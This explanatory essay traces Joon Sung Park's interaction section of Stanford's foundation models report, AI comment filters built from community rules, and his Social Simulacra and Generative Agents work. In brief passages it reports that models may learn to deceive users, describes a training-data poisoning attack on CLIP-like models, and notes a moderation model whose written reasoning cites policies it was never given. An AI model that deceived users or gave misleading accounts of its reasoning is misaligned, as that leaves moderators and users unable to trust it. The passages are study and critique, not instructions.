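# Joon Sung Park and the Stanford Report on Foundation Models

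## What is the report, and which part of it is Park's?

Joon Sung Park is a computer scientist in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. In 2021, as a doctoral student at Stanford University, he was the first of six authors listed on "Interaction", a short section in a very long report on a new kind of AI model. He later became more widely known for using such models to simulate people.

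The report is *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues. It grew out of an informal community that formed at Stanford in March 2021. The members included AI researchers, people who wanted to use the models in medicine or law, and people who worried about ethics or economics. In their discussions they repeatedly found that some of them did not know how the technology worked, others did not know how companies developed it, and the existing literature covered only parts of either. So more than 100 of them wrote a single account together, which they described as an experiment. By August the community had become a formal body, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, with the computer scientist Percy Liang as director. According to the launch notice from its parent institute, Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation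 Models (CRFM)* (2021), the centre had more than 175 researchers in over ten departments and the report was 200 pages long.

The report has 26 sections in four parts. The first part, on capabilities, has six sections: language, vision, robotics, reasoning and search, interaction, and the philosophy of understanding. The second has three sections on applications (healthcare, law, and education), the third has eleven on technology, and the fourth has six on society. "Interaction" is section 2.5 and takes up four of the roughly 160 pages before the references.

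### The basic terms

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training is usually self-supervised, meaning that the training tasks come from the data itself and nobody has to label it. Google's BERT, for example, learned by guessing words blanked out of sentences, and OpenAI's GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word of a text. Both are large language models, which are foundation models trained on text to predict or generate language. OpenAI's CLIP, another kind of foundation model, learned from images paired with text.

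GPT-3 is the report's usual example. It has 175 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, where its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.

Adaptation means fitting the general model to a particular job, and there are two main ways to do it. Developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the job, which changes some or all of its parameters. Or they can leave the parameters unchanged and put the extra information into the model's input as a prompt, which is natural-language text that specifies the task. A prompt can be very short. For example, when "TL;DR" follows an article, a language model tends to continue with a summary.

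In-context learning means adapting a model to a task through the prompt alone. For example, a prompt for sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones might contain three correctly labelled reviews, then a fourth with no label. GPT-3 continues the text with the missing label. Its parameters don't change, so the "learning" lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

This mattered in 2021 because OpenAI had not released GPT-3 and only let a limited pool of people send it text over the internet. Someone with that access could adapt the model by writing a prompt, without a large dataset or a computing cluster. Many of the interaction section's predictions about developers and users depend on this. The method was also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. GPT-3 got much better at addition when the numbers had commas in them, and two nearly identical ways of asking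 for the sentiment of a film review gave different rates of correct answers.

### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues organise the report around two ideas, emergence and homogenization. They use emergence to mean that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. Homogenization means that many applications come to rely on the same methods and, eventually, on the same few models.

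They describe the recent history of AI as a rise in both. With the machine learning of the 1990s, an algorithm worked out how to do a task from examples instead of having programmers specify it, and one generic algorithm could serve many applications. Experts still had to decide which features of an image or a sentence the algorithm should use. From about 2010, with deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), those features emerged from training as well, and many applications could share one network design. With foundation models, whole abilities emerge, such as in-context learning, which according to the report OpenAI neither trained GPT-3 for nor anticipated. Many applications now also share the trained model itself.

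By 2021 this sharing was common in language research, where almost all the leading systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT and T5. Google had also built BERT into its search engine, which had some four billion users. Sharing a model is attractive because one improvement to it reaches everything that depends on it, but defects spread in the same way. The report's security section cites an experiment on models like CLIP in which an attacker could plant a targeted error by altering just two out of three million training examples. Every application built on such a model could inherit the error.

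Either property would be easier to manage alone. If engineers had designed all of a shared model's behaviour, they could at least list what to check before others built on it. If an unpredictable model served a single application, its unexpected behaviour would affect only that application. A model with both properties is widely used and has flaws that are hard to foresee, which is why the report calls "aggressive homogenization through these models" a "risky business".

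The harm a model causes also depends on what people do after training. The report describes five stages: people create data, curate it into datasets, train the model, adapt it, and deploy the result. A model that sometimes produces abusive text might be tolerable if the developers who adapt it add a filter. Park's section concerns the later stages, when developers build applications and people use them or are affected by them.

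### The name and the objections

The authors wanted a new term because they found the existing ones inadequate. "Language model" left out images and other data. "Pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" described the technique but did not convey to outsiders the change in how people build AI. "General-purpose model" did not convey that such a model is unfinished. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, the centre's October 2021 reply to the first reactions, Bommasani and Liang recount several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates, including "polymodel", "inframodel" and "pluripotent model". "Foundation" won because builders lay a foundation first and it is of little use until they put something on it. The authors also meant the word as a warning, since a building on a bad foundation falls down, and they said they could not tell whether the existing foundations were trustworthy.

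Many readers still took the term "foundation model" as a boast. Bommasani and Liang answered that they had deliberately avoided "foundational", which would suggest that the models supply the basic principles of AI. They pointed out that people speak of shaky foundations, but would hardly call something "shaky and foundational". The distinction is real but subtle, since it depends on a suffix, and they conceded that many people found "foundational model" more natural.

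A more serious objection is that a new name could cut the models off from the criticism that researchers had already made of large language models. Bommasani and Liang don't attribute this worry to anyone, but they accept that the risk exists. They reply that the older term would be wrong for models of images, proteins or speech, so people who use the new one have to bring in the history explicitly. They also argue that the new name makes the old criticisms more serious, because a fault in a foundation model is passed on to whatever is built on it. No choice of name can guarantee that people will bring in the history, but the report does so in its opening paragraph, which cites the best-known critique of the time, by Emily Bender and colleagues, who had called language models "stochastic parrots".

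In their reply, Bommasani and Liang also responded to Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who had stressed that perception, action in a physical world and language grounded in that world are important components of AI. They agreed that grounding, the connection of words to the things they refer to, is important. But they denied that this counts against foundation models as such, and gave CLIP and a model trained on YouTube videos with transcribed speech as early examples of models with some grounding. They added that they did not believe foundation models alone were the foundation of AI.

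Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had a different complaint. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, he wrote that the authors had picked the right two themes but had not followed them to their conclusions. He first narrowed the definition of emergence. He called a system whose behaviour nobody built in "self-organizing", and reserved "emergence" for a change in kind that comes from a change in amount, as when ice warms by a few degrees and melts. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic appeared over a thirtyfold increase in model size. If abilities can arrive like that, future systems may soon behave in ways that today's give no hint of, and he named computer hacking and the deception of users as likely cases. He thought homogenization would slow the response, because so much already depends on the same models and data. He estimated that new abilities had taken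 between six months and five years to go from first signs to general use, while institutions often need years or decades to react. He concluded that work on the risks had to start before they were visible.

This criticism is fair to the report's introduction but less fair to the report as a whole. The section on AI safety and alignment discusses models that might acquire skills of deception and strategic planning, and warns that one model used in several critical systems could fail in all of them at once. Steinhardt adds the argument about time. His estimate rests on a few examples and its two ends differ by a factor of ten, so the mismatch with institutions is stark at the fast end and much milder at the slow end. Bommasani and Liang thanked him for his commentary but did not answer this argument.

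### Who wrote what

The interaction section lists Park, Chris Donahue, Mina Lee, Siddharth Karamcheti, Dorsa Sadigh and Michael S. Bernstein, in that order. Park is not listed on any other section in the parts on capabilities, applications and technology, or on the inequity and fairness section that opens the part on society. Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote the safety section that bears on Steinhardt's complaint.

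Bommasani and colleagues say that the people named at the head of a section wrote it, but that many discussions ran across sections, so the contributions to each generally came from a wider group. Some of the ideas in section 2.5 may therefore have started with people not named there, and Park may have influenced other sections without being credited. Drew Hudson made all the report's figures, including the diagram in Park's section, in consultation with each section's writers.

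The report does not explain the order of names. Its main author list is roughly alphabetical, apart from Bommasani and Hudson at the front and Liang at the end, so Park's place in it does not indicate his role. The six names on the interaction section are not alphabetical, and Park's comes first. In computer science, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the senior researchers come last. The last two here, Sadigh and Bernstein, were both Stanford professors. So Park probably led the writing, but this is an inference from custom, and nothing in the report confirms it.

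The authors note that not all of them hold every view in the report. Its sections even differ on what a foundation model is. According to the introduction, foundation models "generally" learn by self-supervision. The philosophers and linguists who wrote section 2.6 say that there is no precise technical definition, then treat self-supervision as the one trait that all such models share. The lawyers who wrote section 3.2 add that the model must adapt quickly and with little labelled data. A sentence from one section is therefore weak evidence of what another section's authors believed.

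Bommasani and colleagues state that Liang "initiated and conceptualized the framing and structure of the overall report", and that he and Bommasani led the writing and gave guidance on individual sections. Emergence and homogenization as organising ideas should therefore be credited to Liang, and the choice of the word "foundation" to the group that debated it. Park can be cited, jointly with his five co-authors, for the argument of section 2.5. It would be a mistake to quote the report's warnings about deceptive or misaligned models as his, whatever he may have thought of them.

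## What does the interaction section argue, and has it held up?

Park and his five co-authors start from a problem that designers of AI products faced in 2021. Designers usually build a rough version, watch people use it, and change it. But to get a model for a particular task, a team had to gather a lot of data, pay for computing and find people who could train the model, which made quick changes difficult. AI was also hard to design with because it could respond unpredictably, and in so many ways that people struggled to form an accurate idea of what it would do.

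The interaction section predicted that foundation models would make prototyping much easier but might make the unpredictability worse. It described the gain with two terms from a 2000 paper by Brad Myers and colleagues on software for building user interfaces. A tool's threshold is how hard it is to start building something with it, and its ceiling is how much people can achieve with it. Both are low for a simple form builder and high for a programming language. A foundation model might combine a low threshold with a high ceiling, because someone with no training in machine learning could describe a task in a prompt, and the same model could handle many other tasks.

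The same generality also makes the models unpredictable. A spam filter can make only two kinds of mistake, but GPT-3 could answer a request with almost any text, and the authors cited work showing how hard it was to keep it on the intended task. They expected building to get easier but didn't promise reliable results, and they recommended more research on making the models predictable, for example by fine-tuning them or improving prompts.

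### What the authors wanted for users

Park and his co-authors expected the forms of interaction to change a great deal but the principles of good design to change very little. Following Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, they argued that AI should augment people's abilities, not replace them. They also wanted designers to weigh automation against direct control. For example, an email program that files messages automatically saves effort, but the user may miss a message they would have wanted to see.

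They also argued that designers should gather users' values directly. They pointed to two existing methods: participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help design it, and value-sensitive design, which makes those people's values an explicit part of the design work.

This mattered more with foundation models because a model could express views that ran against a community's goals or, worse, act on them without the community noticing. For example, a comment filter might remove more posts written in one dialect, although nobody had put that in the rules. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* says this would place "a large burden" on the groups using the models, who would have to monitor and adapt them. These groups therefore spend some of the time they save in building a system on checking it.

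The section raises other worries as open questions. If a model writes people's emails, will recipients still trust them, and will people's own writing styles change? Who is the author of what a model generates, and could people exploit the confusion over who is responsible?

Park and his coauthors also warned that foundation models learn from observed data, which does not necessarily show what causes what. They asked how to ensure that using the models leads to "a desired future and not a repetition of the past". For example, a model trained on moderation records can learn which comments moderators deleted, but the records don't show whether the deletions improved the discussion or what would have happened without them. If the moderators were unfair to newcomers, the model may well be unfair to them too. Park and his coauthors accepted that these problems were not unique to foundation models,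 but expected them to become more common as AI applications became easier to build.

### A community that writes its own filter

The last part of the section is about the line between developers and end-users. In 2021 few users had the data, computing power and expertise to make a model that suited them, so most took what developers gave them. The main example of why this fails is a filter for problematic comments, which may work in one online community but not in another. A forum for adult content tolerates things that others don't, and a science forum may reject a harmless anecdote because it isn't based on research.

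Reddit, which consists of many separately run forums called subreddits, has many such cases. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that members of r/RoastMe are supposed to insult each other's appearance, which would break the civility rules almost anywhere else. Self-promotion is spam in most subreddits, but forums for showing creative work require it. Even a single forum's keyword list can match the wrong words. In moderation records collected for *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), Reddit's AutoModerator tool removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the banned string "tren".

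Park and his co-authors suggested that a community could make its own filter from a prompt. The members agree on a written description of what they don't want and put it in the prompt. The model then compares each new comment with the description and classifies it. If the community's norms change, the members edit the text. They don't need a labelled dataset or any further training of the model. Their values also enter the system directly, because they wrote the rule themselves.

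In the same passage, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that people could misuse this power to silence certain members. The model cannot detect whether everyone agreed to a rule or a few moderators imposed it. In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource barred AI projects and added new rules. According to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026), those rules also stopped solo maintainers and non-English speakers from sharing their work. Moderators can do this without AI, but an AI filter would let them apply such a rule to every post with little effort.

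### Can non-experts build with prompts?

Early evidence suggested that prompting was harder than it looked. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, "Why Johnny Can't Prompt", as finding that non-experts who prompted opportunistically were largely inefficient at getting language models to do their tasks. Part of the difficulty came from misunderstanding the tool. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people using language models for help with software, one participant thought the assistant "works same as a search engine". Participants also dismissed the written guidance on prompting as unnecessary because they found it faster to keep adjusting their own prompts.

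By 2025 people were building whole applications this way. "Vibe coding", a term from early that year, means describing software to a model in ordinary language and letting the model write the code. One of the more ambitious examples in the 2021 section was a business owner who would describe a product and get a full website. In *Good Vibrations?* (2025), which draws on interviews and posts from Reddit and LinkedIn, one commenter wrote that vibe coding was "dramatically lowering the barrier for non-technical users to create full web apps". The study also found that people new to software development could have particular trouble conveying what they wanted.

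*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who built an app for managing school trips, working entirely in Romanian. She made it at the end of an online course on Google's AI, during which she built a portfolio of more than 20 pieces. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool generate the app, tested it and got the bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed without expert help. Her success shows that the threshold for building an app had fallen a long way since 2021, although the work still took a lot of care. A single success can't show how often people fail.

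Background skills still make a difference, as the title of *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) indicates. The study's tasks were mostly applications with a graphical interface, where users can see whether a button works. This probably made the tasks easier for beginners, who would have more trouble noticing a hidden fault, such as an app that stores personal data insecurely. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide for medical staff who don't program, cites research in which expert programmers still needed their expertise but used it to direct the model and manage the information it worked from.

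Park, Forlizzi and Zimmerman (2025), in *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models*, examined 85 applications from papers at two conferences on human-computer interaction to learn which applications of these models succeed. (The first author is Minjung Park of Carnegie Mellon University, not Joon Sung Park.) The researchers had originally planned to learn what the models could do by building prototypes to give feedback on posters, analyse tables, classify messages, scan résumés and standardise references. All of these efforts failed, and most of the prototypes created more work than they saved. The researchers often couldn't tell whether their prompts were at fault or they were asking too much of the model.

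So they turned to working applications that other people had built, and estimated how good the model had to be for each one to be useful. Finding a picture of a cat in a large collection requires only moderate performance, because any cat will do, while finding every picture with a cat in it requires excellent performance. None of the 85 applications needed excellent performance. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based on published descriptions, and the models have improved since. But the pattern makes sense, because many of the applications offered several versions to choose from or a draft to revise, so a bad output did the user little harm.

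All 85 applications also put an interface between the user and the prompt. Some took example images or offered sliders, and some turned a vague request into a better prompt. The builders were researchers, so the results from Minjung Park and colleagues are weak evidence of what untrained people can build. The results do suggest that builders found a bare prompt box a poor tool for many users.

Models have not removed the need for skill either. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting, still describes writing an effective prompt as skilled work that can be hard even for experienced users, and notes that a slight rewording may change the output. This is often tolerable in an app that its builder tests and uses. It is a bigger problem in a comment filter, because the filter's mistakes affect people who never see the prompt and may never learn why their comment disappeared.

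### Do written rules work as filters?

In October 2025 OpenAI released a tool very close to the one imagined in the 2021 report. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. A conventional classifier learns only from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to the policy, so changing the policy means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can just edit the policy text. One of OpenAI's examples is a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Anyone can download the model and modify it.

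OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports mixed results. In the hardest test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. The larger version did so for 46.3% of the items, against 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the model it was adapted from. One error among several policies was enough to fail an item, so it may still have got most individual decisions right. On an older set of moderation examples, it scored 82.9% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. OpenAI also reported that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still do better, and that the model's written reasoning could include policies nobody had given it. This could mislead a moderator who reads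 the reasoning to check a decision.

OpenAI ran these tests mainly on its own policies. Kachwala and colleagues built PluRule from the rules of real communities, which makes it a closer test of the 2021 example. They took 13,371 comments that human moderators had publicly marked as violations, from 1,989 subreddits, and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had replied to. A model receives the community's description and rules, and must pick the rule that a comment breaks or answer that it breaks none. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%, and GPT-5.2 scored highest, at about 58%. Adding the rest of the discussion, the original post and its images raised its score by only two or three points.

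The models' performance varied widely by type of rule, from 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion to 47% on evidence, 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments. They did best on the norms that most communities share, which a generic filter could also enforce, and worst on the local norms that were the reason for wanting a custom filter.

The comparison with 50% can mislead, though, because a filter that never flags anything is useless. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) give a more informative breakdown in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Given only the comment and the rules, GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 41% of the violations and passed 69% of the acceptable comments. If 50 of a community's 1,000 comments broke a rule, a filter with those rates would correctly identify about 20 violations and wrongly flag nearly 300 acceptable comments. The filter would probably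 do better on an ordinary day, since PluRule draws its acceptable comments from discussions where a moderator had to step in.

The scoring is also strict. In one example, a user of r/santamonica accused another of working for a developer and called the developer an "a-hole". The moderators had applied a rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, which counts as an error even though it might have satisfied a moderator who only wanted to catch bad comments. GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so the exact figures will become outdated.

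Human moderators sometimes disagree, which limits how well any filter can do. Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits, mostly political and controversial ones, and found disputes between moderators in about one case in seven. They gave six language models a community's description, its rules and a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The best model scored 0.61 on cases that moderators had settled without dispute, and about 0.51 on disputed ones. These scores probably understate what the models could do, because the models didn't see the surrounding discussion. Almost 40% of the comments were in the records because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and in those cases the comment's own text may give no clue to the decision.

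Several findings suggest that a community's written rules leave out much of what its moderators know. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested models on 97 subreddits and found that those adapted to a particular community beat generic ones, which supports the 2021 argument against generic filters. But ChatGPT did no better with a subreddit's official rules than with only its name. Mazzoni and Failla added past decisions to the rules they gave Jev, a model that takes ordinary text but returns a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. In the six largest communities, Jev gave exactly the right answer 52.7% of the time with the rules alone and 65.1% when it also had the five most similar past cases. The share of violations for which it named the right rule rose from 37% to 62%. This is probably because five removed posts give a fair idea of what "low-effort posts" means when the rule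 against them doesn't define it.

The gain was smaller across PluRule's full range of communities, from 48.4% to 53.6%, and a second model, Laya, got slightly worse in the six large communities. Training on many communities' rules may also help. *Asking For It* (2025) presents models trained on moderation records from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar site. The models also worked well on communities and rules they had not seen in training.

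The 2021 warning about repeating the past applies to using past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge that precedents may reproduce earlier inconsistency or bias. A community that wants to treat newcomers better than it used to would be giving its filter examples of the behaviour it is trying to change. It could choose the examples by hand, but its members would then be preparing labelled data again, though only a little.

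Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, raise objections to the approach that better accuracy would only partly address. A community's prompt ranks below the instructions of the company that made the model, so those instructions may override the community's rule. Moderators who stop deciding cases lose the knowledge they gained by doing so, and may start rewording rules to suit the model. They may also keep the prompt secret so that users can't get around it. The paper concludes that models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot answer for a decision when someone appeals. It does not measure these effects, but they are plausible given how moderation works, and they weaken the 2021 hope that a written prompt would bring a community's values directly into the system.

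Reddit is now trying the idea on a large scale. In August 2026 it expanded a test of Rules Hub, in which moderators write rules in plain language and an AI enforces them in context (The Next Web, 2026). According to Android Authority, Reddit had tried it with moderators from more than 700 communities and opened it to newly created subreddits, but did not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. Moderators can test a rule on old posts first and read logs of the AI's decisions, which helps with the monitoring foreseen in the 2021 report. According to Reddit, quoted in Social Media Today, they can also choose whether to send a comment that triggers a rule to a queue, filter it, or remove it. Judging by the PluRule results, the queue is by far the safest choice for rules about relevance or low effort, and even civility rules would produce many mistaken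 removals if no moderator checked the AI's decisions.

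## How did these ideas carry over into generative agents?

In 2021 Park and his co-authors imagined an online community that describes the comments it doesn't want, so that a language model can filter them out. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write comments instead. It filled a planned community with generated members and conversations, so that its designer could see what might go wrong before anyone joined.

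Designers usually test a new community with a few volunteers. A small, friendly group rarely produces trolls or spam, so these problems tend to appear after launch, when they hurt real people. One experienced moderator told the researchers that basically all the rules are set "in reaction to the dumpster fire".

### A subreddit with no people in it

The researchers built a tool called SimReddit on top of GPT-3. The designer enters the community's goal, its rules and about ten personas, each with a name and a short description such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 extends the list to 1,000 personas with related interests.

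To create a post, the program writes a prompt that contains one persona, the goal and the rules. The prompt ends with the opening tag of a headline in HTML, the code behind web pages. GPT-3 learned from many web pages, so it tends to write a headline followed by the closing tag, and the program stops it there. Replies work in much the same way, but the prompt also includes the thread so far. The program chooses at random whether to add another reply to a thread.

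The rules only influence the output. In one example, a persona described as "a bully and a troll" called impressionist painters "a bunch of melancholic idiots". When the prompt included the rule "be kind", the same persona wrote that it didn't like the painters much but could see why others did.

A function called WhatIf lets the designer pick a comment and choose who answers it, or write a moderator's warning and see how the offender reacts. Multiverse regenerates a thread or a whole community, with different results each time. The researchers included it so that designers wouldn't treat any single result as a forecast. One participant, who was planning a forum on machine learning, tried threatening a troll with a block and got three possible answers: an apology, a sneer at the community, and a protest that the troll was only telling the truth. The participant decided that the troll could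 stay after the apology, but deserved a permanent ban for the sneer and a temporary one for the protest.

To test whether the conversations were plausible, the researchers regenerated 50 subreddits created after GPT-3's release, so the model could not have copied them from its training data. Participants saw a real conversation next to a generated one and tried to pick the real one. On average they got 41% of the pairs wrong, where guessing would give 50%. When crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) wrote the fake conversations, the error rate was 32%. For SimReddit's conversations, the rate fell from 41% to 21% when the researchers left the community's goal and rules out of the prompt, but only to 34% when they left out the personas. The goal and rules therefore did more than the personas to make the text convincing. The test measured whether a conversation could pass as real,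 which is much easier than predicting what a community's members will do.

In the second evaluation, 16 people who had designed or moderated online communities used SimReddit to plan a new one. The researchers asked them to revise their designs after reading the generated posts, and all but one did. This is weak evidence that the tool helped, because no comparison group revised a design without it. The participants' observations are better evidence. One had planned a plain list of events in Pittsburgh, and saw generated members looking for friends to go with. Another, planning a forum on international affairs, read a generated post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realised that the ban on misinformation would not keep out troll farms. The study did not test the revised rules on real members.

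The interaction section had treated a model's ability to produce offensive output as something communities would have to monitor. That ability was useful for this tool, since a simulation in which everyone behaves well would not help a designer write rules.

### Giving the personas a memory

SimReddit's personas had no past beyond the current thread, which is a bigger problem when a character is simulated over a whole day. When researchers gave a language model the description of a student called Klaus and asked what he would do at a given time, the model had him eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and one. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Generative Agents* by building a memory around the model that then powered ChatGPT. They note that describing agents as acting is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency, and they compare the agents with Disney characters.

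Each agent has a memory stream, a list of plain English sentences recording what it has done and perceived, with the time of each. The full list soon becomes too long for a prompt. A summary of everything fits, but when the researchers tried this with Isabella, a café worker, her answers became vague. The program therefore gives each memory a score and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt, as many as will fit:

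score = a × recency + b × importance + c × relevance

The researchers set the weights a, b and c all to 1. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the current situation into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The program then rescales each of the three measures so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

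Suppose someone asks Isabella about her plans for tomorrow. An hour ago she noticed that the refrigerator was empty, and 24 hours ago she talked with her friend Maria about a Valentine's Day party. Both memories are examples from the paper, but the numbers are invented. If the oldest memory in the stream has gone unused for 48 hours, the recency values rescale to 0.98 for the refrigerator and 0.47 for the conversation. If importance ratings in the stream run from 1 to 9, the refrigerator's rating of 2 becomes 0.13 and the conversation's rating of 7 becomes 0.75.

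| Memory (invented numbers) | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.21 |
| Talk with Maria about the party | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.12 |

The party ranks higher, so Isabella's answer will probably mention it. If recency had three times the weight, the refrigerator would rank higher, by 3.17 to 3.06. The choice of weights can therefore change what an agent appears to care about, and the researchers suggested tuning the three measures in future work.

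The second part of the design is reflection, which adds the general conclusions about people that a list of events doesn't support. Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The program gives the language model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for three broad questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, prompts the model for insights, and stores these in the stream with pointers to the evidence. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. When asked without reflections whom he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus named Wolfgang, a neighbour he met often but only in passing. With reflections, including one about his passion for research, he chose Maria, who was also doing research.

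The third part is planning. Each morning the language model drafts the agent's day in five to eight blocks, then divides these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan also goes into the memory stream, so Klaus now has a record of his lunch. At every step, the program prompts the model to decide whether the agent should react to its surroundings. If so, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. If the reaction is to talk to someone, the model also writes the conversation line by line, using what each agent remembers about the other.

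### The party in Smallville

The researchers put 25 of these agents in Smallville, a cartoon town like those in the game *The Sims*, and ran it for two days of game time. The run took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars. Each agent began with one paragraph about its job, habits and acquaintances. The memories of one agent, Isabella, also included an intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café.

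By the end, Isabella and 12 other agents knew about the party, and the researchers traced each one's knowledge to a conversation in its memory. Five of the 12 came. Of the other seven, three said they had something else to do, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. News that an agent called Sam was running for mayor spread from one agent to eight. The share of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 17% to 74%.

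The researchers gave Isabella the idea of the party and gave Maria a crush on Klaus, whom she brought along, but they didn't script the invitations or the decorations. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Park told the story as though the party had been Isabella's own idea. The paper's version is less charming but still notable, because the plan could have failed at many points. Isabella might never have told anyone, and her guests might have forgotten. The figures come from a single two-day run, so they don't show how often such a party would succeed.

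For a more controlled test, the researchers interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions and their views of others, first with the full design and again with parts of the memory switched off. They also had crowdworkers watch an agent's life and answer in its voice. Then 100 other people ranked the answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox uses to rate players.

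| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers in the agent's role | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

Each part of the memory helped. The version without any memory represents earlier methods, including social simulacra, so the test also compared the new design with Park's previous one. Park and colleagues report a gap of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom ratings. This figure exaggerates how strongly people preferred the full design, because those standard deviations measure uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more people vote.

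The comparison with humans is weaker. The crowdworkers did not do significantly better than the agents without memory, and four sets of the crowdworkers' answers had to be replaced for poor quality. The researchers say they meant this comparison as a check on basic competence, not a measure of the best that people could do. Believability also depends on how an answer strikes a viewer. Smallville's residents are fictional, so the simulated Isabella's answers could not be checked against a real person's.

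Many of the errors came from retrieval. An agent called Tom remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but was not sure there was a party. Agents also embellished what they knew. One credited a neighbour named Adam Smith with writing *The Wealth of Nations*. Some agents walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom because they assumed that dormitory bathrooms have room for several people.

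The agents were also too polite. The researchers thought this might come from instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. Mei ended a chat with her husband by telling him it was good talking to him as always. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, even a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and eventually said she was very interested in literature.

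### What the later papers took from the report

Michael Bernstein, the interaction section's last author, and Percy Liang, who led the whole report, co-wrote both later papers with Park. The section's other four authors did not work on either paper.

*Social Simulacra* cites the report for the range of language tasks that models can handle and for the risk that people will misuse the models. *Generative Agents* cites it, together with the paper that introduced GPT-3, for what the researchers call their key observation, that large language models encode a wide range of human behaviour from their training data.

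The report's introduction comes closer to that observation than Park's interaction section does. Bommasani and colleagues write there that people create all data and that most data is at least implicitly about people. Park's section only warns that models learn from observed data and may lead to a repetition of the past. This was a reason for caution in 2021, but the later papers depend on the same property, because a model that has learned how people behaved can imitate them.

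The interaction section and *Social Simulacra* also both cite work by Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues on how norms differ across Reddit communities. Besides the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Generative Agents* shares at least three sources with the section: Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen on letting non-experts train classifiers, Eric Horvitz on dividing initiative between user and machine, and Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes on direct control versus software agents. These three are well known in human-computer interaction, so the overlap mainly shows that the authors were working in the same field.

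The idea that carried over most clearly is the hope in the interaction section that prototypes would become easy to build. SimReddit applies this idea to a community, where the crowd is the difficult part to mock up.

But people appear in the section only as builders and users of applications, never as subjects to simulate. The closest idea in it is that models might generate a unique experience for each player of a video game. The section doesn't contain the memory design either. That design draws on older research on believable characters and on programs that keep memories and act in cycles of perceiving and planning. Those programs could only choose from procedures that people had written by hand. In Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, Park said that researchers had given up on believable humanlike agents about ten years earlier because the problem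 was too difficult.

The word "emergence" has different meanings in the report and in "Generative Agents". In the report it refers to what a model can do after training, such as in-context learning, while in "Generative Agents" it refers to what a group of agents does, such as spreading the news of a party in Smallville, with the model's parameters unchanged. Nobody specified the behaviour directly in either case, but what the group does depends on what the model can already do. The model had presumably learned from a great deal of text how people invite each other to parties, so Smallville does not show that such customs would arise among agents that had never encountered them.

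The report's introduction contains a hint of the later work. Bommasani and colleagues list topics that the report leaves out, including how foundation models could aid computational social science, which uses computing to understand society. This was one clause in a long document, and nothing links it to Park in particular.

### Park's own account

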